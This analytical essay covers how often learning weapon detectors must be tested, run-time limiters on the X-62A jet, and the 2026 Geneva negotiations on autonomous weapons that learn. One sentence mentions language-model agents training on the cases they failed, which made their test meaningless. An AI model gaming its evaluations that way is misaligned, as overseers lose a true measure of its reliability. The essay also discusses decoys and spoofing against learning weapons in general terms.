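When the U.S. Army revised Patriot's software after the 2003 shootdowns, it tested the system again because the old results applied only to the old software. An army that updated its drones' detector every night would have to retest the drones every day. A test measures how often one version of a weapon fails under the conditions tested, and changing either the version or the conditions can make that failure rate wrong. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire similarly describes certification as approval for specified conditions at one point in time, which may mean less as a system keeps learning.

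### How many trials a version needs

The 3/n rule used earlier is an approximation. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that the example drone attacks the wrong thing on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, testers need 2,995 flights without a mistake. If the army changes the detector daily and every version needs its own evidence, they need about 90,000 flights a month.

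| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one version | Clean trials for 30 daily versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 89,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 898,680 |

With 20 test drones each making ten flights a day, the army would need 15 days to complete the 2,995 flights required to approve one day's update. If a drone made a single mistake during the tests, the army would need about 4,740 flights to reach the same conclusion.

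Even 90,000 clean flights would not justify 95% confidence in all of the month's 30 versions. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 flights has a 5% chance of getting through its 3,000 test flights without a failure. If all 30 versions were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 6,400 clean flights for each version, or 192,000 in all.

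The arithmetic also requires the trials to be independent. If testers make 100 flights and take 30 pictures of the same tractor on each, they have 3,000 pictures but perhaps only 100 independent trials, which can rule out a failure rate of 3% but not 0.1%. The test fields must also resemble the real ones, and the testers must recognise every failure. Colijn and Podar object that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". That is fair, though testers who watch what the drone hits will notice some failures they never thought to look for.

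Testing alone is impractical for finding the rarest failures. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours, or tens of millions of years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

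### When an earlier version's record still counts

Testers can sometimes use an old system's record to assess its replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines when that record can support claims about a new system that people believe is better. Engineers have long reasoned this way about mechanical parts, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that software brings extra difficulties.

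The old version's test record helps if there are good grounds to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose testing has made assessors 95% sure that the old detector fails less than once in 1,000 flights, and they are 99% sure that the update has not made it worse. They can then be at least 94% sure that the new detector meets the limit, because the two doubts add up to at most 6%. After 30 such updates, that minimum falls to 65%. To keep it at 90%, they would need to be more than 99.8% sure about every update.

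*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains the cautious form of this reasoning. Assessors state only the beliefs they can support, and the calculation takes the most pessimistic answer across all sets of starting beliefs consistent with them. The same approach covers an unchanged system moved to a new place. An army that moved a frozen detector from dry ground to mud would therefore need a reason to think that mud was no harder for it, and the earlier examples suggest that mud is harder.

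An update also has to be no worse on each kind of mistake. One that finds many more guns but misidentifies slightly more tractors as guns could lower the overall error rate and still kill more farmers.

### Making updates cheaper to check

A simulator could fly the drone a million times overnight. If the drone never failed, that would put its failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million. But suppose 2% of real flights involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a grain auger, and the drone fails on half of those flights. Its real failure rate is then 1%. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out, and testers still need real flights to learn what the simulator is missing.

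Regression testing means running a new version on old cases to check whether it can still do everything the previous version could. In the earlier example, the first learning step made the detector count the tractor as a gun. A regression test that included the tractor would have caught that error.

The comparison is useful even where nobody has labelled the pictures. The new version can fail on an object that the old one got right only if their answers differ, so

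new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of 100,000 recent pictures. People need to inspect only those 400 to see what the update changed. An update that recognises striped trucks should disagree with the old version on striped trucks. If it also disagrees on white vans, somebody should check those pictures before the weapon flies with the update. Developers must also keep some pictures out of training. If they train on every case that a version fails, as some of the language-model agents described earlier did, the test no longer shows how well the detector will do on new pictures.

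Developers can also limit how far an update moves the parameters. The learning step that endangered the tractor changed the parameters by (0.256, 0.16), a distance of about 0.30. If a cap held that movement to 0.05 a day in the same direction, the real gun would cross the threshold on the third day, with the tractor still at 0.46, and the tractor would cross it on the fifth. A daily cap only delays the tractor's crossing, so developers should measure the distance from the last version that testers fully approved and require new trials when it reaches a set limit.

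Distance is also less informative in a large network, where a small change in the parameters can sharply change a few answers. A cap on the share of answers that change would be easier to interpret. Either kind of cap could help settle which updates count as "substantial". Simmons-Edler and colleagues say American policy on autonomous weapons uses that term without defining it.

If a bad update gets through anyway, the army can automatically restore the last approved version, a step engineers call rollback, but it needs a rule for when to do so. In the earlier example with one gun in every 200 vehicles, the approved detector flagged about 15 vehicles in 1,000, and about 35 after its false alarm rate tripled. A rule that restored the old version after more than 25 flags in 1,000 vehicles would catch the bad version about 94% of the time and wrongly reject the good one less than 1% of the time.

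At 100 vehicles a flight, the rule needs records from ten flights, and by then some drones may have attacked the wrong vehicles. It would also trigger by mistake if the enemy moved more guns into the area. And the version it restores may be the one that already misidentifies vehicles with the enemy's new paint.

### Testing a machine that learns during the mission

A weapon that learns in the field can still be tested in principle. Its parameters change, but the procedure that changes them can stay fixed, so testers can treat a whole mission as one trial. They start the drone from the approved version, let it learn for half an hour, record whether it attacks anything it shouldn't, and wipe what it learned before the next trial. After 2,995 missions with no such attack, they can make the same claim about the learning drone as about a frozen detector.

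The claim covers only drones that start real missions from the approved version. If a reusable drone keeps what it learned, it starts its second mission with software that nobody has tested. Long missions are also slow to test. For the mine that waits 180 days on the sea floor, 2,995 full-length trials would take nearly 1,500 years if run one after another, though an army could run many at once.

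The bigger problem is that the drone's experiences in trials must resemble those in war, where an enemy can choose what the drone learns from. A drone that learns can be harmless at the start of a mission and dangerous after 20 minutes of carefully arranged decoys. Testers would have to try sequences of experiences, and there are far more possible sequences than single pictures.

### A fixed program around a learned one

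Engineers can avoid holding every version of the learned software to this standard if they put a fixed program around it and test the fixed program thoroughly. A run-time limiter is a simple program of this kind that overrides the learned software when the software is about to cross a set limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) recommends designing the two separately, with the learned software designed for performance and the limiter only for safety. It adds that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

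The best-documented case is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In December 2022, machine-learning software from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying the jet. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights up to September 2023, when the software flew against a human pilot in another F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

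The learned part was the software that decided how to fly, which developers trained in simulation and retrained between flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers changed the control software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

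The fixed part was a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits and that the school left it unchanged when installing the learned software. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip, things still look as if they are "going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

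Safety pilots were aboard throughout and could disengage the software themselves, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but we cannot tell from it how often the safety trips intervened over the whole programme, or how often the software would have broken a limit without them.

The 21 flights prove little by themselves. Engineers kept changing the software, and even if every flight had used the same version, 21 flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above 13% per flight. The confidence came from the safety trips, which had been in use for two decades. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the trips let the team update the software and fly it again within hours.

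### How the newer limiter works

The safety trips switch the learned software off completely. In September 2024 the X-62A tested a limiter that takes over gradually, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

1. People write each limit as a number that stays positive while the jet obeys it. For an altitude floor, the number is the jet's altitude minus the floor.
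2. They write a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees.
3. During the flight, the limiter keeps calculating what would happen if the backup began at once. The smallest safety margin along that path is h.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as h shrinks.

The mixture is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

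where λ = e^(−βh) as long as h is positive, λ is 1 when h reaches zero, and β sets how late the limiter steps in. If h is in metres and β is 0.01, the backup has a weight of under 1% with 500 metres to spare, 37% with 100 metres and 100% with none.

The limiter has to predict the jet's path because a jet cannot stop at a boundary. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.35 km. A program that checked only the jet's present position would start the turn at the boundary, and the jet would fly more than two kilometres past it.

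A human pilot, not learned software, flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 tests, the limiter kept the jet inside its geofence (a boundary on the map) and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the limiter's model simplifies how the real controls respond. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the lower altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the model. They developed the system they tested, and Singletary runs a company that develops such technology.

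Evidence that a limiter of this kind can restrain learned software comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a test in which a neural network flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft and the limiter steered the X-62A away.

### Several layers with the same sensors

Hobbs and colleagues planned a flight test with four layers: a neural network to steer, a limiter to prevent collisions and keep the jet in its area, the older safety trips, and a safety pilot. The jet would fly only in daylight and clear weather, with almost no other traffic nearby.

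These layers could fail together, like the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile. For example, if the neural network and the limiter both rely on satellite navigation, an enemy who feeds them a false position can mislead both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes the general point that separating a limiter from a learner does not prove they are independent, and that engineers must examine any sensors, power, processors and memory the two share.

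### The X-62A in 2026

Until recently, the X-62A's learned software did not have to find its opponent with real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this as a gap in the programme, along with contested surroundings and adversaries that do not cooperate. A test in April 2026 began to fill the sensor gap. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an infrared sensor tracked a real T-38 jet and that learned software used the data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed. Even if none did, and all 27 intercepts used the same version of the software, the results would rule out only a failure rate above about 10%.

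EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a copy of the school's own release, reports that a second set of tests that month put another company's learned software aboard. The tests also tried improved safety rules to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by users. A radar and more computing power are to follow. Neither release mentions jamming, decoys or firing a weapon, so this work is evidence about flying safely, not about choosing targets.

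### What a limiter cannot check

The example drone could carry a limiter that keeps it inside its 5 km box, ends the mission after 30 minutes and caps its speed. Instruments measure position, time and speed, so the limiter doesn't depend on how the drone classifies objects. But it wouldn't prevent mistakes inside the box. In the earlier example, 199 of the 294 vehicles that the detector flagged were not guns, and it would still flag them even with a perfect geofence.

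To stop the drone from attacking civilian vehicles, the limiter would need a number that stays positive while the target is military. No instrument measures whether a target is military, so the limiter would have to infer it from the camera picture, as the detector does, or from other sensors whose readings also need interpreting. If it used a second learned detector, testers would have to establish that detector's error rate too, and the same mud, paint or auger might fool both detectors.

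Recent research on cars extends limiters beyond steering, but it addresses easier problems than weapons pose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, all of which a program can calculate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception. A car can safely brake for any solid object without knowing what it is, but a weapon's limiter can't use that rule, because a drone that avoided every solid object could not attack.

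A limiter could instead look for signs that the detector is unreliable, such as a picture unlike any in training, and hold fire. That could protect a tractor under unfamiliar netting. But it would also spare every truck in new paint, so the enemy could protect its trucks by repainting them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same trade-off for cars, where needless interventions make the perception system available less often. The check would also fail to protect an ordinary tractor with an auger if the picture resembled the training images and the detector misidentified the tractor with high confidence.

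How much testing a limiter saves therefore depends on which part of the weapon learns. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes X-62A flights with software that links machine learning to estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. If such software makes a jet swing too hard, a limiter can measure the swing and correct it, even if no one has tested every state the software might reach. A limiter can't correct target recognition this way, so an update to it still needs enough new trials, or a strong enough reason to rely on earlier ones.

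People also choose the limits. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly gone to the gas station where its operators sent it. If the same operators had drawn a geofence around the station, the geofence would not have stopped the drone.

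## What law and military rules say about weapons that learn

Limits on where a drone may fly and what it may attack are useful only if its software cannot change them. Under the 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This clause is the closest states there have come to a rule on whether a weapon may learn after launch, but it has no legal force, and its wording changed several times in 2026.

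### What the clause would mean for the drone

The draft does not define "mission parameters". For the example drone, the obvious candidates are the target type, search box and time limit that the operator chooses before launch. The detector's own parameters are separate, but changing them can change what the drone attacks under the same orders. If the detector learns in flight to score tractors above 0.5, the drone will attack tractors even though its orders are still to attack self-propelled guns.

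The clause can therefore be read narrowly, as protecting only the operator's instructions, or broadly, as also covering changes in what the drone accepts as matching them.

| Change during the flight | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The drone adjusts its steering to a gusty wind | Allowed | Allowed |
| It learns to ignore wooden decoys | Allowed | Forbidden if significant, although it only prevents attacks |
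| It learns to recognise guns in new paint | Allowed | Forbidden if significant |
| It finds no guns and starts attacking tanks | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| It searches for longer than 30 minutes | Forbidden if significant | Forbidden if significant |

The broad reading better explains the reference to machine learning. A drone could extend its own time limit with a line of ordinary code, but a detector usually starts accepting new objects through learning. The narrow reading would not cover most learning in the field.

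A frozen detector complies on either reading, and so does one that people retrain between missions and load themselves. A hand-written program might not comply. If a programmer adds a rule that widens the search area whenever the drone finds fresh tracks, the drone changes its mission without learning anything. The clause covers this too, because it gives machine learning only as an example. The programmer could reply that a person authorised the change by writing the rule. In September, delegations had much the same argument about software that modifies itself.

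### How much change is significant

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the word "significantly" had already raised concerns by the time of an online consultation on 28 January 2026. The word is hard to apply. If the drone widened each side of its box from 5 km to 5.2 km, the area would grow by about 8%, from 25 to 27 square kilometres. That would hardly matter over empty fields, but it would matter a great deal if the added area contained a village.

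Small changes also add up. If the drone lengthened each side of the box by 1% a minute, no single step would look significant. But after 30 minutes, the box would measure 6.7 km on each side and cover 45 square kilometres, 82% more than the operator chose. A workable rule would have to compare the current mission with the one the operator authorised, rather than with the mission a minute earlier.

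It is not even clear what to measure for the detector. In the earlier example of drift, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 3% more than halved the share of flagged vehicles that were guns. An engineer might call that two-point rise minor, but a farmer in the box would not.

### When a human authorises the change

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the draft from 5 June and draft final reports from 7 July and 3 September. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement on the July draft, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty summarised the clause as an assurance that only a human can change a system's "target and mission parameters". Her summary is closer to the broad reading, since it mentions the target separately.

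The chair then proposed new wording for the September session, under which mission parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human executed or authorised the change. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) covers the debate on this wording, but it is not an official record, so the delegates' exact words are uncertain.

This version might permit more learning than its predecessor because people can authorise changes in advance. An operator could sign a form before launch approving whatever the detector learns in the next half hour, without knowing what that will be. A more careful operator could approve only the one-way learning described earlier, in which the drone may learn to spare decoys but not to attack anything new. If the drone has no radio link, the operator cannot approve each change as it happens.

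Belgium's delegate wanted to tighten the wording by requiring that the human be one "operating the system", out of worry that a weapon might propose a change to someone who worked for the manufacturer, who would then approve it. Israel's delegate proposed to loosen the wording so that it forbade only modifications that would violate international humanitarian law. He argued that lawful updates can take place within legal and technical limits that people set beforehand, with nobody involved during the operation.

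Israel's objection has some force, because a tired officer can approve an unsafe update, and what a drone learns without approval can be harmless. But armies already have to obey the law of war, so Israel's version would add little to their duties. It would also be hard to apply in time, because it may become clear only after an unlawful attack that a new version of the detector would lead to one. By contrast, investigators could check a log to see whether anyone had approved the change.

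China's delegate was also concerned that the clause might require constant human control during an operation and rule out reliable ways for people to delegate authority to the weapon. The United States said it had consistently objected to the clause on practical and legal grounds. The United Arab Emirates supported the clause.

Denmark welcomed a smaller change, the removal of the words "while active in an operational context". Those words would have limited the clause to operations. Without them, it could also apply to a server that retrained the detector every night and sent the new version to the drones without anyone's approval. No person would then be deciding what the drones attacked the next day, even though the army might call this retraining between missions.

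In the draft of 3 September, the chair used "material" throughout in place of "substantially". In his presentation, he said he made the change because of the older term's "unhelpful ambiguity" (United Nations, 2026). The new word is also ambiguous, but it suggests a useful test. Lawyers often call a fact material if it would have affected someone's decision. By that standard, a change to the drone's mission would be material if the operator would not have launched the drone had he known about it. Adding the strip that contains the village would be a material change, but adding 8% more empty field would not.

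### What survived in September

The group adopted its report late on the session's last day. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its deadline. This is why some accounts date the agreement to 5 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed to it. UNODA now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

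Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated its view that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye would have had no reason to say this unless the paragraph still restricted changes to mission parameters. The statement does not establish the clause's final wording or whether it still mentioned machine learning, and delegates had an evening of work left. But Human Rights Watch did not include the clause in its list of the main things that the final text had lost.

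Türkiye's two examples, navigation and self-protection, are very different. Navigation mostly affects how a drone reaches its target. Self-protection can mean dodging an interceptor, but for a ship's gun it means shooting at whatever appears to threaten the ship. If a gun could learn what counts as a threat and still be within its authorised mission, the exception would cover the most dangerous kind of learning.

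The clause applies only to weapons that fit the group's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. The chair explained that a system is not excluded if it chooses its own targets from a category, as the example drone does. A system sent against a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, may be excluded. If scouts photographed three guns in the morning and a commander sent drones against those three, the drones might fall outside the rules, even if they ran the same software as the example drone and could learn just as much.

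### The words about predictability

Besides the clause on mission parameters, the July draft included a requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also called for traceability and explainability, meaning roughly that people could reconstruct what a weapon did and understand why.

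Human Rights Watch says that the adopted report contains none of these references, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The group that adopted the report also removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations.

The December draft also prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. In the September debate, the Red Cross said existing law already requires this kind of control over effects, so in its view the duty applies regardless of what the report kept.

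The same weapon can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose a drone with an unpredictable detector and one warhead searches a stretch of desert with no civilians. Its user can still anticipate the effects well enough, since the worst outcome is a single explosion in an empty place. The rule about effects might allow this flight, but a requirement that weapons function predictably would keep the drone out of service everywhere.

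States that prefer the rule about effects can point out that the law has always judged weapons by what they do in a particular attack. But if nobody has to show that the detector is predictable before the army buys it, the commander who chooses to use it in the desert has to judge that alone. This is harder if the weapon learns in the field, because he also needs to foresee what it will have learned by the time it attacks.

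The loss of traceability matters for learning too, because without records outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon has changed since it was tested. Türkiye also stated that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. A state could therefore promise that its weapons did not learn in the field, and other states would have little way to check.

### Two more years

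The treaty's review conference took up the report in November 2026. Anews reports that states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, for example as a new protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

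The work should therefore end in 2028, and it could produce anything from a protocol to a set of recommendations. Until then, the law of war applies to weapons that learn as it does to other weapons, and states set the more specific rules for their own forces.

### Where China, the United States, Britain and the Red Cross stand

China was early to treat learning as a reason for concern. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: lethality, full autonomy throughout a task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution". China used "evolution" to mean that a device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expect.

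This objection to learning is narrower than it first appears. If the definition requires all five characteristics, a weapon that learns but has an off switch doesn't meet it. The criterion also refers to learning that exceeds human expectations, and a drone that learns to recognise repainted guns does what its makers hoped. In September 2026 China resisted the clause on mission parameters, which is consistent with this narrow reading. At the same session it called human control a core element but wanted to remove references to limits on scale, duration and area.

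The American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A fixed program and a learning one can therefore be in the same category. As of the primer's March 2026 edition, the directive was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

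The 2023 directive requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, to show that it is still safe and works as intended. An army that retrains its detector can meet this requirement by testing each version before loading it. The requirement is much harder to meet when a drone learns in flight, because a drone that updates its detector in minute 12 cannot return to the test range before it attacks in minute 14. Its developers would have to argue that they had already tested the whole learning process and that those tests covered the update in minute 12.

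In Geneva, the United States did not press for an equivalent rule. Its delegate said the law always requires three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. He would require people to monitor a weapon, redirect it or cancel its attack only "to the extent feasible". The United States therefore sets stricter rules for its own learning weapons than it was willing to see in the Geneva text.

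Britain focused less on the moment of attack. Its delegate said that the group should consider a weapon's whole life cycle, and that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. The Ministry of Defence takes a similar approach in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. On this view, a well-tested limiter could count as a control even if nobody watched the drone. Learning in the field would be acceptable if the limiter, the tests and the commander's judgement together kept the attack lawful. How strict this standard is would depend on how much evidence the ministry required.

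The Red Cross proposes the strictest limits, including the bans described earlier on unpredictable weapons and those that target people. It also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude civilian objects that an army is using. Its working paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service before the strike.

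This restriction would prevent one of the worst errors that learning could cause. The detector described earlier learned to give all white vans higher scores. A van is a military objective only while the army uses it, so under the Red Cross rule the drone could not attack vans at all, whatever it had learned. But the rule would not stop the drone from mistaking a tractor for a gun.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

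Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to carry out a legal check, called a weapons review, before they adopt any new weapon. The reviewers must decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Some important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

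Reviewers can read the conditions in a hand-written program themselves, but for learned software they depend on engineers' test results. If a weapon's detector learns in the field, those results apply only to the weapon as it was at launch.

Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad write in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) that in situ learning, in which a weapon keeps learning after an army deploys it, is a particular complication for reviewers. Article 36 assumes that a state first studies or acquires a weapon and its forces use it later. If the weapon changes itself during use, the reviewers have finished their work before the changed version exists.

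Under the December draft, states should review any ordinary modification that has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Suppose an army updates its detector every night and each legal review takes a lawyer five days. Thirty updates would need 150 days of work a month, or about seven full-time lawyers. If a technical comparison showed that only three of the updates were significant, one lawyer could do the reviews.

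But the engineers who make the comparison would then decide which updates the lawyers see, so the reviewers should set the threshold and have each version compared with the last one they approved.

No such sorting is possible for a drone that learns in flight. A state could instead review the learning process together with its limits. Suppose a drone starts every flight from the approved version, can learn only to withhold attacks, and loses what it has learned when the flight ends. The state might conclude that this drone is lawful over open country. That would be a real review because the reviewers would know how far the drone could change. They would know much less about a drone that could add new kinds of target.

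Delegations also disagreed about what evidence reviewers need. On 2 September they debated whether simulations should be realistic, representative or variable, as recorded in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Like Belgium and others, it was also concerned about the word "substantial", because a state that set a high threshold for it could leave most of its updates unreviewed.

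By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". Türkiye understood this to mean that each state would review weapons under its existing obligations, so reviews by states outside the protocol might not change.

### How much must a commander foresee?

The law does not require a commander to predict a weapon's effects perfectly. Singapore made this point in September, and Canada suggested the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Legal scholars have proposed several standards for weapons that learn, and these lead to different answers about the drone.

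Alan Schuller's *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017) proposes a standard of reasonable predictability, under which a commander may use an autonomous weapon if he can reasonably foresee that it will comply with the law of war. The commander need not foresee its every movement. Schuller accepts that people can control a weapon lawfully through its programming alone, but holds that nobody should in effect hand a computer the decision to kill. The standard does not forbid learning, but it is easier to meet when the software cannot change after testing.

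In *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017), Peter Margulies argued that commanders owe "dynamic diligence". They must assess the weapon regularly, be able to adjust it, and limit how long it operates, its range and the civilian harm it may risk. Norway similarly proposed in September that people should be able to act on their judgements about a weapon, and to judge again when circumstances change. Margulies's standard fits a drone that returns to its crew after half an hour much better than a mine that learns alone for 180 days.

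*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Shin-Shin Hua, 2019) proposes the third standard, optimal predictability. The optimal amount is not necessarily the maximum. Some loss of predictability may be worth accepting if a weapon can learn to tell soldiers from civilians better.

An invented comparison shows how the standards differ. A frozen drone has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong target on every flight. A learning drone has a 0.6% chance on 49 out of 50 flights, but on the other flight an enemy's decoys mislead it and the chance rises to 20%. The learning drone's average is about 1%, half the frozen drone's.

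| Standard | Result for the two drones | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable predictability | The frozen drone has the better case, since its user knows the risk of each flight | Fixed programs and frozen models |
| Dynamic diligence | The learning drone may fly if people check it often and keep its flights short | Retraining between missions, and brief learning in the field |
| Optimal predictability | The learning drone may be preferable, since it makes fewer mistakes on average | Learning in the field, if the gain is large enough |

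A supporter of reasonable predictability might still accept the learning drone over open country, where even a 20% chance of hitting the wrong thing may endanger nobody. Near a village, the commander would need to know whether this was the one bad flight in 50, which he cannot know in advance. Dynamic diligence does not solve this problem, because the crew would discover the bad flight only after it ended. Each of the standards allows some autonomous weapons to be lawful, so none supports the view that no machine should kill.

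Optimal predictability also depends on how often decoys mislead the learning drone, and an enemy who noticed that they worked would put out more of them. If decoys misled the drone on one flight in ten instead of one in 50, its average chance of attacking the wrong thing would rise to about 2.5%, and the frozen drone would be safer.
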